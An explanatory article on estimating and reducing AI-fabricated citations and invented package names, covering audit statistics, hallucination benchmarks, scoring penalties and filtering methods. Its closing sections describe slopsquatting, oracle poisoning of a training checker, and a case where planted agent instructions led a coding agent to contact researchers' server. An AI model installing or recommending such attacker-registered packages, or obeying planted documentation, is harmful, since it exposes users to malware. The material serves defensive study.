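To estimate how many references in a collection are fabricated, a checker's scores only have to be right on average. If 3% are fabricated, even a checker that gives every reference a 0.97 probability of existing produces the correct total. But somebody had to learn the 3% from labelled references, and the estimate assumes that the same rate holds in the new collection. If the true probability in a new collection of 1,000 references is 0.98, the correct total is 20 but the checker's scores give 30, so an error of one percentage point in the scores inflates the estimate by half.

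### Correcting for the checker's errors

If a checker's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the share of references it flags. The flags consist of the fabrications it detects and the real references it wrongly flags, so:

flagged share = fabricated share × detection rate + (1 − fabricated share) × false alarm rate

Solving for the fabricated share gives:

fabricated share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

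Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example of 10,000 references, bibtex-updater flagged 664, or 6.64%. With its detection rate of 0.820 and false alarm rate of 0.051, the formula gives the correct fabrication rate of 0.0154/0.769, or 2.0%.

The result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate because most of the flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The table shows the effect of such errors. The last column is for a collection in which 30% of references are fabricated and the tool flags 28.17%.

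| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimate if 2% are fabricated | Estimate if 30% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041 | 3.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.051 (correct) | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.061 | 0.7% | 29.1% |
| 0.080 | −1.8% | 27.3% |

The last row uses the tool's false alarm rate on HALLMARK's second set of references, which gives an impossible negative share. Even the rate of 0.051 was measured on only 513 real references, so it is known to within about two percentage points. That uncertainty alone allows any estimate from zero to more than 4%. Measuring the rate to within half a point would take about 7,400 references known to be real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 0.82 to 0.72 would raise the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

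The correction fails for a checker that can't distinguish real references from fabricated ones. In the comparison by Badalova and Mayr, HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than problematic ones, so the correction's denominator is −0.02. One extra percentage point of flags would lower the estimate by 52 percentage points.

When fabrication is rare, a count of fabrications is reliable only if the false alarm rate is either close to zero or measured very precisely on the same kind of material. Getting the rate close to zero usually means having people review the flags. Two large audits of the scientific literature in 2026 illustrate these two approaches.

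### Two audits of the literature

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that judged references one at a time. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit covered 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which the researchers could check the 97.1 million that had an identifier.

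CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. A program fetched the record that each identifier led to and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If they disagreed, the reference went through several filters. The system used AI partly to recognise harmless differences such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The program then searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a mismatched reference as fabricated if none of the four contained it, and as an error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

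The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one paper in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

The method labelled only about 42 in every million checked references as fabricated, so its false alarm rate had to be extremely low. The researchers estimated its precision at 91%. If that applies to the 4,046 references labelled fabricated, about 360 of them are real works, which is fewer than four false alarms per million references checked. At bibtex-updater's false alarm rate of 5.1%, there would have been nearly five million false alarms.

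The researchers did not estimate the detection rate, so the number of fabrications the audit missed is unknown. The audit also left out 28.5 million references without a usable identifier. Counting these as "unknown", the fabricated share could be between 0.003% and 23%. The true share is surely near the bottom of that range, but the omission still matters because a nonexistent paper is less likely to have an identifier than a real one.

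In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were fabricated without deciding which ones were. They took 111 million references from papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They searched for each title in a local index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found no match for 4.9%. Using a language model to remove web pages and other non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining unmatched references in Google Scholar.

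Some real works had no match, as happens in any such search. But the unmatched share was fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and then it rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as their method's error rate and count only the excess above it as hallucinated.

| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
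| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections in 2025.

The excess is the numerator of the correction formula, the flagged share minus the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate comes from papers that predate chatbots. This is a clever way around the shortage of labelled references, since those papers supply millions that no chatbot could have invented. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by the denominator, so the more fabrications the search accepts, the further their figure falls below the true rate. The search accepts any real title with invented authors, for instance, and any title that several other papers have cited, even if they all copied the same invented reference.

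The estimate assumes that the false alarm rate has stayed the same since 2022. The rate may have risen, because the newest papers cite works that the indexes have had less time to add. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would explain more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central, but only a twentieth of the excess in SSRN. But slow indexing can't easily explain the other patterns Zhao and colleagues found. The excess was larger in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing, and in papers by small teams. Authors named in hallucinated references were also 22% less likely to match any known researcher.

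Some of these comparisons required a value for each reference, so every unmatched reference from the same period received the same probability of being hallucinated. If the unmatched share had risen from 0.20% to 0.47%, for example, that probability would be 0.27/0.47, or 57%. This is useful for averages, but it doesn't help an editor tell which unmatched references are hallucinated.

The two audits' results differ widely for biomedical papers. For August 2025 alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabrications in PubMed Central as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team covered only the open-access papers, which explains part of the gap, but the rates per paper also differ. PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fabrications per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 fabrications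 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

Both estimates can be right only if the *Lancet* audit caught just 4% or so of the fabrications. This is possible because it skipped references without identifiers and removed doubtful cases, so its count of 4,046 is best read as close to a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably nearer to the true scale, but it could be well off for PubMed Central, where the excess is small and a modest change in the baseline would matter. The audits' results match much better on timing, with the steepest rise starting in mid-2024 in both.

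The two estimates also have different uses. Topaz's team can name the affected papers, so publishers could correct them. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works. The other estimate doesn't identify individual papers, but a funder deciding whether the problem deserves money would learn more from it.

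Neither audit shows how often models fabricate. Authors remove some fabrications before they submit, and paper mills (companies that sell fraudulent manuscripts) may have produced others without a chatbot. To measure the models themselves, researchers question them directly.

### Right, wrong and declined

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. Google later corrected it and trimmed it to 1,000 questions under the name SimpleQA Verified. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which is much like an existence verdict with an "unknown" option. Google's score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

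AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses harder questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is 100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions), so declining carries no penalty and a wrong answer cancels a right one. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

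These measures can rank the same models differently. The following three models are invented, and each faces 1,000 questions.

| | Always guesses | Declines when unsure | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 500 | 0 |
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Google's score for SimpleQA Verified | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 20 | 40 | 0 |
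| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 20% | 0% |

A model can raise its accuracy by guessing. Google's score slightly favours a model that declines. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total of questions and attempts, so one more guess raises it if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model scoring 0.60 therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 30% sure. Under the net score, a guess helps only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that never answers has the lowest hallucination rate.

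How often models decline to answer depends heavily on the prompt. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified independently, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since August 2026, as Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains, it has told models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asked for their best guess. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy and has retired its older scores. Its results now measure factual recall and no longer show whether a model would decline a question it can't answer correctly. They can't be compared with earlier results, such as the 72.1% that Google DeepMind (2025) reported for Gemini 3 Pro.

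AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only if they are confident. When it launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on this harder version, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

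Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It didn't answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. The lowest rates are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Only about one in eight of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gave was wrong, which is far below 57% because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A more accurate model has fewer of those questions.

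If the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model got wrong or declined, answering more questions correctly can raise it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model with 790 correct answers, 120 wrong and 90 declined out of 1,000, these two parts contribute 10.04 points to the total. If the model then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, because the same 120 errors are divided by 200 instead of 210, and the contribution falls to 10.00. The effect is tiny, but a measure of truthfulness shouldn't penalise extra correct answers, and the net score doesn't.

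The counts of correct, wrong and declined answers are more useful than these summaries. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy was higher, but its net score was slightly lower. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Asking about things that do not exist

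HalluLens, a benchmark that Yejin Bang and colleagues published in 2025, includes a test of whether a model will accept a false claim that something exists. Questions with a known answer don't show this. The researchers generated names for nonexistent animals, plants, medicines, businesses and other things, and asked models to describe them. The right response is "I don't know of any such thing." The score is the share of names for which the model gives a description anyway.

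Researchers who test models with invented names have to be sure that the names are unused, which is as hard as proving that a reference is fabricated. An invented company name may belong to a real shop in a town nobody searched. The score also measures only how a model responds when a user introduces a false name, not how often the model fabricates one itself. A model could do well on the test and still often cite papers that don't exist.

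A model that refused to describe anything would get a perfect result on such a test, so researchers also need to ask about real things. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports correct and mistaken refusals for several small models. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3.5-9B, which had the best overall score, declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered, though it got fewer than half of the answerable questions right.

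### Unsupported and contradicted claims

Researchers often split long answers into separate claims and check each one. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of claims in a text that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Suppose a biography makes 50 claims, of which the source supports 40, contradicts four and doesn't mention six. By this measure, 20% of the claims fail. But only 8% are known to be false, so the share that is false lies between 8% and 20%, as with existence verdicts that include unknowns. Counting all ten unsupported claims as hallucinations is a form of the closed-world assumption, because it treats the source as complete.

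Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied the same confusion in question answering. Many benchmarks store a short reference answer and use a program to decide whether a model's answer is hallucinated. The program may apply either of two rules:

- **Faithfulness:** an answer is hallucinated if the reference doesn't support everything in it.
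- **Factual correctness:** an answer is hallucinated if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false.

If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference answer is "George Eliot", the answer "George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans" counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness rule and as correct under the other rule. Faithfulness makes sense for a summary, which should add nothing to its source. It is the wrong rule for a benchmark presented as a measure of truth, because it penalises models for correct details.

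The researchers labelled 900 answers from three small models by hand for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them independently, and the two agreed well. The automatic labels agreed much less with the human ones. When language models did the labelling, replacing a prompt based on faithfulness with one based on factual correctness improved agreement in most cases and reduced the number of correct answers labelled as hallucinated. The answers were the same under both prompts, so part of a published hallucination rate may come from the wording of the grader's instructions.

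### Making a wrong answer cost more

Ordinary tests penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, declining to answer is never the best way for a model to get the highest score, however uncertain its answer is. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth may give some credit for expressing uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fairly good answer that contains hallucinations.

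They propose choosing a confidence level *t* and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is above the stated confidence, *t*.

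With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives a penalty of 2, but that corresponds to a *t* of two thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

This is the earlier cost rule in another form. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer scores 10 points below a correct one, and declining scores 1 point below. The same 10-to-1 ratio applies to the editor who would do ten manual searches to avoid printing one fabricated reference. The AA-Omniscience net score corresponds to *t* = 0.5, and plain accuracy to *t* = 0.

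The invented models from the earlier table would get these average scores per question:

| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Declines when unsure | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each model ranks first at some value of *t*, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the value. A model given the penalty can guess freely at *t* = 0 and answer only the questions it is most confident about at *t* = 0.9, so a single model could be the best at every level. Researchers could also compare a model's error rates at different values of *t* to check whether it adjusts, which would test its confidence without asking it for a number.

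Epoch AI's change of prompt is some evidence that models would adjust to a stated confidence threshold. Its instruction amounts to a threshold of *t* = 0, and nearly all the models it tested stopped declining to answer. That doesn't show that a model told to answer only when more than 75% sure would do so. When Kim and colleagues encouraged models to abstain from judging references, GPT-5.1 abstained much more often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly became more likely to answer "exists".

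There is less evidence that leaderboard penalties change how companies train models. The leading net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, even though the questions became harder. Of the questions it didn't get right, Claude 4.1 Opus gave a wrong answer to about half instead of declining, and the share for Claude Fable 5.2 is slightly higher. The best score rose because the newer model knows far more, not because it declines more readily. The 4% rates of the two Gemini models show that a company can train a model to decline, but these results don't show that the scoring was the reason.

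*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but points out a limit of the remedy. Changing how a benchmark is scored directly affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark, as sometimes happens. The paper links hallucinated use of software tools to training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without the right number earned no credit. A company that trains on its own private questions can keep rewarding guesses however public benchmarks are scored.

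Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that any published *t* is somewhat arbitrary, because the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies between users. They add that three outcomes are too few, since the scheme treats a date that is off by one day like a wholly invented one and gives no credit for a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn".

Penalties also magnify the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but the grader wrongly marks 2% of its answers as hallucinated because they include true details missing from the reference. Its measured accuracy would be 0.98, but at *t* = 0.9 its score would be only 0.80, because each of those answers loses 9 points instead of earning 1. A model that left out the extra details would score 1.00, so a benchmark with this flaw would reward shorter answers even when they are no more truthful.

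## Removing fabricated items from a model's output

A developer can connect a checker to a language model and remove fabricated items before anyone reads them. With existence verdicts, a program can delete items that fail a lookup, ask the model to try again, or let the model cite only what a search has found. With probabilities, the program or the model can withhold doubtful answers. All these methods lose some correct answers, and the number lost depends largely on what happens to items that the checker can't confirm or rule out.

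### Deleting items and trying again

The simplest filter looks up every item and deletes those that the index doesn't contain. Package names suit this filter well because registries are complete, but it can still delete correct answers. Python modules such as "os" and "json", for example, come with the language, so the registry doesn't list them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. With ordinary settings, 32.3% of the Python names the models gave were missing from the registry, but only 24.7% were neither in the registry nor built into Python. A filter that checked only the registry would have been wrong in nearly a quarter of its deletions.

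Code that relies on a deleted package won't run, so some systems ask the model for a replacement. In Raj and Sahu's system, Llama 3.1 8B writes the code, and a program extracts the package names and looks them up in the Python registry. Their classifier then judges the names that exist. If either check flags a name, the model tries once more at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random. If that fails too, Llama 3.3 70B takes over.

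On 300 prompts, 186 first attempts passed. The second attempt fixed 28 of the other 114 answers, and the larger model fixed 14 more, bringing the total pass rate to 76%. The remaining 72 answers still contained flagged names, so the system would have shown a warning. About a third of the prompts were adversarial, so 76% is a low estimate for everyday use. Both models come from the same family, and the larger one failed on 84% of the prompts it received, so Raj and Sahu suggest using a fallback model from a different family.

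Some of the rejected code was probably correct. The program reads names from import statements, and a project's import name can differ from its name in the registry. "PIL" is the correct way to import Pillow, for example, but the classifier flagged it 36 times. It and five similar names account for 54 of the 179 flags. Churilov found the same problem in earlier versions of the study of five 2026 models and removed 144 to 207 such mentions per model from the count of invented packages.

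### Three ways to prevent invented packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (2024), a study led by Joseph Spracklen, analysed 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, and 21.7% for open models. The five models in Churilov's study, at 3.6% to 5.0%, are about as reliable as the commercial models of 2024. Spracklen's team tested three methods of lowering the rate, separately and together:

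- **Retrieval:** before the model answers, a program adds five statements about real packages that seem relevant to the task.
- **Self-refinement:** the program asks the model whether the packages it named are valid, and has it answer again without any it calls invalid, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuning:** developers train the model further on its own earlier answers, after removing the invented packages.

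| Method | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama because that model classified most package names as valid, including those it had invented. Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder solved 51.4% of a standard set of coding problems before fine-tuning and 25.3% afterwards, and CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

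In the newer tests by Djire and colleagues, retrieval lowered the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. It lowered the rate for Python, Ruby and Rust but raised it for JavaScript by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Self-refinement lowered the overall average to 25.6%, as did making the model choose the most probable token at every step.

The methods that reduced invented package names also reduced real ones. The published rates imply that, for Python, the models gave about 60,000 real names with ordinary settings, 53,000 with retrieval, 39,000 when they always chose the most probable token, and 32,000 with self-refinement. Not every lost name was useful, since a shorter list also leaves out irrelevant packages. But self-refinement removed nearly half the real names and, on average, reduced invented ones no more than changing one setting did.

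### Citing only what a search returned

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a method that gives a model no opportunity to invent a reference:

1. A program searches an index and gives each document it finds a label, such as R1.
2. The model writes an answer based on these documents and cites them by label only.
3. The program checks that every label in the answer belongs to a document from the search. If one doesn't, the model has to answer again.
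4. The program replaces each label with the title, authors and link stored in the index.

The model never writes an author's name or a DOI, so it can't assemble a chimeric reference. Any wrong details come from the index.

Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind appear to use a similar design. Tay took 50 references from each and ran them through a checking service. The service confidently matched 93, of which 14 had minor errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. Some lacked a DOI, and one title, "Cite Unseen", had become "Unseen". A filter that deleted every flagged reference would have removed seven real works and no fabrications. The test suggests that adding a second checker to this design produces little except false alarms, though it was small and informal, and finding no fabrications among 100 references is compatible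 with a fabrication rate of up to about 3%.

The method has a drawback that the test couldn't show. The model can cite only what the search returned, so it can't cite a relevant paper that the index lacks or the search ranked too low, even if it learned about that paper in training.

The labels also don't guarantee that the cited source supports the claim. The model may attach R1 to a statement that came from R2, or cite the right paper and exaggerate its findings. A program can sometimes catch a wrong label by comparing the statement with both documents, but detecting exaggeration usually takes careful reading.

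### Letting models check their own links

A chatbot that searches the whole web has no fixed list of documents, and it may write a web address from memory instead of copying one it visited. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, built a tool that tests links and sorts them into four groups:

| Result | Meaning |
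|---|---|
| Live | The page loads |
| Dead | The page is missing, but the Wayback Machine, a web archive, has a saved copy |
| Probably invented | The page is missing and the archive has no copy |
| Unknown | The server gave another response, or none |

Their study first measured links from ten systems that had answered research questions. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of a system's links failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% also had no archived copy and were probably invented. The difference between the two rates can show where a system's links come from. OpenAI's deep research agent had a failure rate of 10.1%, but only 3.5% of its links lacked an archived copy, so most of its failed links pointed to real pages that had gone offline. For GPT-4.1, every failed link lacked an archived copy, which suggests that the model wrote those links without retrieving the pages.

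Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that block automated visitors as failures. But gaps in the archive can inflate the rates, because a real page that the archive never saved looks invented once it goes offline. The true rate could therefore be lower for sites that the archive rarely crawls.

They then let three models use the tool while answering 435 questions, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing.

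| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed links without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Failed links with the tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Links still unknown | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Live links per question | 8.7 | 8.6 | 14.6 |

The improvement is large, though its size depends on which links one counts. Among all the links that GPT-5.1 proposed, 2.4% were dead or probably invented. The model also has to act on the tool's results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that it had flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links didn't work.

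The low failure rates leave out the unknown links. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked automated visitors, while 11% were dead. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its unknown links include dead ones that make up about 2% of all its links, in addition to the 0.8%. Deleting the unknown links would remove those, but it would also remove good links that make up about 18% of the total, or roughly eight for every dead one. Most readers would be worse off. Scholarly sources would be especially affected, because many of the pages that block automated visitors belong to academic publishers.

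The models may also have become more cautious. GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in an earlier run without it on a larger set of questions. Differences in set-up may explain some of the gap, but a low failure rate is less impressive if the model leaves out most of its good links to achieve it.

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu and others, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Newer systems may do better, but checking whether links work can't measure how well the cited pages support the claims.

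### Withholding doubtful answers

When there is nothing to look up, or a lookup would take too much time or money, a program can use confidence scores instead. It shows answers that score above a threshold, set by the rule described earlier, and withholds the rest or sends them to a search. A developer can also let the model decide by giving it a value for each outcome.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt of this kind. They asked the model for its confidence and told it that a correct answer would score 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers asked for its best guess, so that they could count the correct answers the prompt had suppressed.

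They used PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. For a fair comparison, they set the confidence threshold so that each model answered as many questions as it did under I-CALM. The table converts their rates into answers per 100 questions.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45 right, 52 wrong | 56 right, 44 wrong | 31 right, 66 wrong |
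| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 right, 6 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | almost no answers |
| Confidence threshold | 38 right, 18 wrong | 47 right, 23 wrong | 19 right, 26 wrong |
| I-CALM | 36 right, 20 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | 22 right, 23 wrong |

I-CALM removed about half or more of the wrong answers. It also removed 19% of the answers GPT-5 mini got right when it had to guess, 12% for Gemini and just under 20% for Llama. It was clearly better than a threshold only for Llama, and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini. Just permitting the model to say "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, since Llama then declined to answer nearly everything.

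The payoffs influenced the models, but the models didn't follow them closely. Answering is worth more than declining only if the probability of being right, *p*, is above 0.7, because *p* − (1 − *p*) must be above 0.4. Only 65% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, 68% of Gemini's and 49% of Llama's, so all three answered many questions they should have declined. If the payoffs had been real, a model that declined every question would have earned 40 points per 100 questions, while the three models would have earned 34, 37 and 21 with I-CALM.

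Changing the penalty and reward in the prompt had uneven effects. In one version, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 should have made it decline every question, since no answer could earn more than 1. It still answered some, and the share that were wrong fell to 28.5%, but it withheld about a third of its correct answers instead of a tenth. These results are a problem for the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state a penalty in each question, at least for models that developers haven't trained to respond to it.

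Running a search for each question the model declines could recover some of the lost answers. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini declined about 44 of every 100 questions, and its best guess would have been right for about nine of them. Searching only for those 44 takes less than half as many searches as searching for all 100, but it doesn't correct the 20 wrong answers that the model gave anyway. For coding assistants, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) recommends a stricter rule of always searching before downloading anything, regardless of the assistant's confidence, because searching first substantially reduces the number of invented names.

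### Training a model against a checker

Developers can also build such payoffs into training. The model answers many questions, a checker grades the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Another approach adds a token that means "I don't know" and trains the model to give it some probability whenever its answer would be wrong. Both approaches train the model on the checker's wrong verdicts as well as its correct ones.

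In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained two models to invent fewer package names. Each model writes code and lists the packages it needs, and a program compares each name with a saved copy of the Python registry. The training raises the probability of names in the registry, lowers the probability of names that aren't, and keeps the rest of the text close to what the original model would write. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues. After training on the original prompts alone, 12.7% of the packages listed for new prompts were invented, compared with 3.9% after six rounds of rewording.

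| | Invented packages before | Invented packages after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

Coding ability fell far less than with the 2024 fine-tuning, though the larger model still lost four points. A simpler method that only lowered the probability of invented names reached 7.2% and 13.8% with almost no change in coding scores. All these figures come from 40 reworded versions of 20 prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had selected because they provoked many invented names. The effect on ordinary programming questions may differ.

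The training rewards a name for being in the registry, whether or not it is the right package for the task, as one of their examples shows. For a web framework that had to support the WSGI and ASGI standards, the original model recommended packages named "wsgi" and "asgi", which weren't in the registry. Training moved the probability to "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", which passed the check. But "wsgiref" comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

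An attacker could exploit this by registering an invented name before the developers copy the registry. The training would then make the model more likely to recommend that name. Churilov calls this "oracle poisoning", after the checker's role as an oracle, and found that such registrations occur but are rare.

Training a model against a reference checker that treats "not found" as "does not exist" would also penalise the model for citing real theses and reports that the index lacks. The model could then earn a perfect score by citing only famous papers. To prevent this, developers can leave "unknown" items out of the training signal, or check by hand whether a sample of them exist.

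### When attackers register invented packages

Filtering by lookup stops working once somebody registers an invented name. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for this practice. The attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names they repeatedly invent, and uploads malware under them.

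Models repeat invented package names often enough for someone to register one and reach users who try to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, models repeated 58% of their invented names within ten further attempts at the same prompt. Churilov found 104 names that all five of the 2026 models had invented, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from claiming some of these names.

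In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often told users to install "huggingface-cli", a package that didn't exist. Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads may not have come from people following a model's advice, but an attacker would need only a few.

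Churilov measured how often this happens without a researcher's help. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, 25 (about 1%) were in the registries by early November. At least one of these packages contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously removed malware. For 13 of them, the JavaScript registry npm keeps a placeholder, so a simple lookup would still return "exists".

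Attackers can also register names in bulk. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports a campaign that placed nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, with plausible names like those that models invent. Documentation can mislead an automated assistant in the same way. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), researchers registered an unclaimed package name mentioned in a website's instructions for AI agents, and a large company's coding agent contacted their server within an hour.

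A registered package can be the wrong one without being malicious. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four in the Python registry. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The user needs "tabula-py".

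These cases also limit methods that work while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring the model as it generates each name. A monitor that accepts every registered name will also accept an attacker's package. *We Have a Package for You!* instead suggests a list of known good packages, chosen by popularity for example, but calls this a blunt method that needs constant updating. The list would also exclude good packages that are new or obscure.

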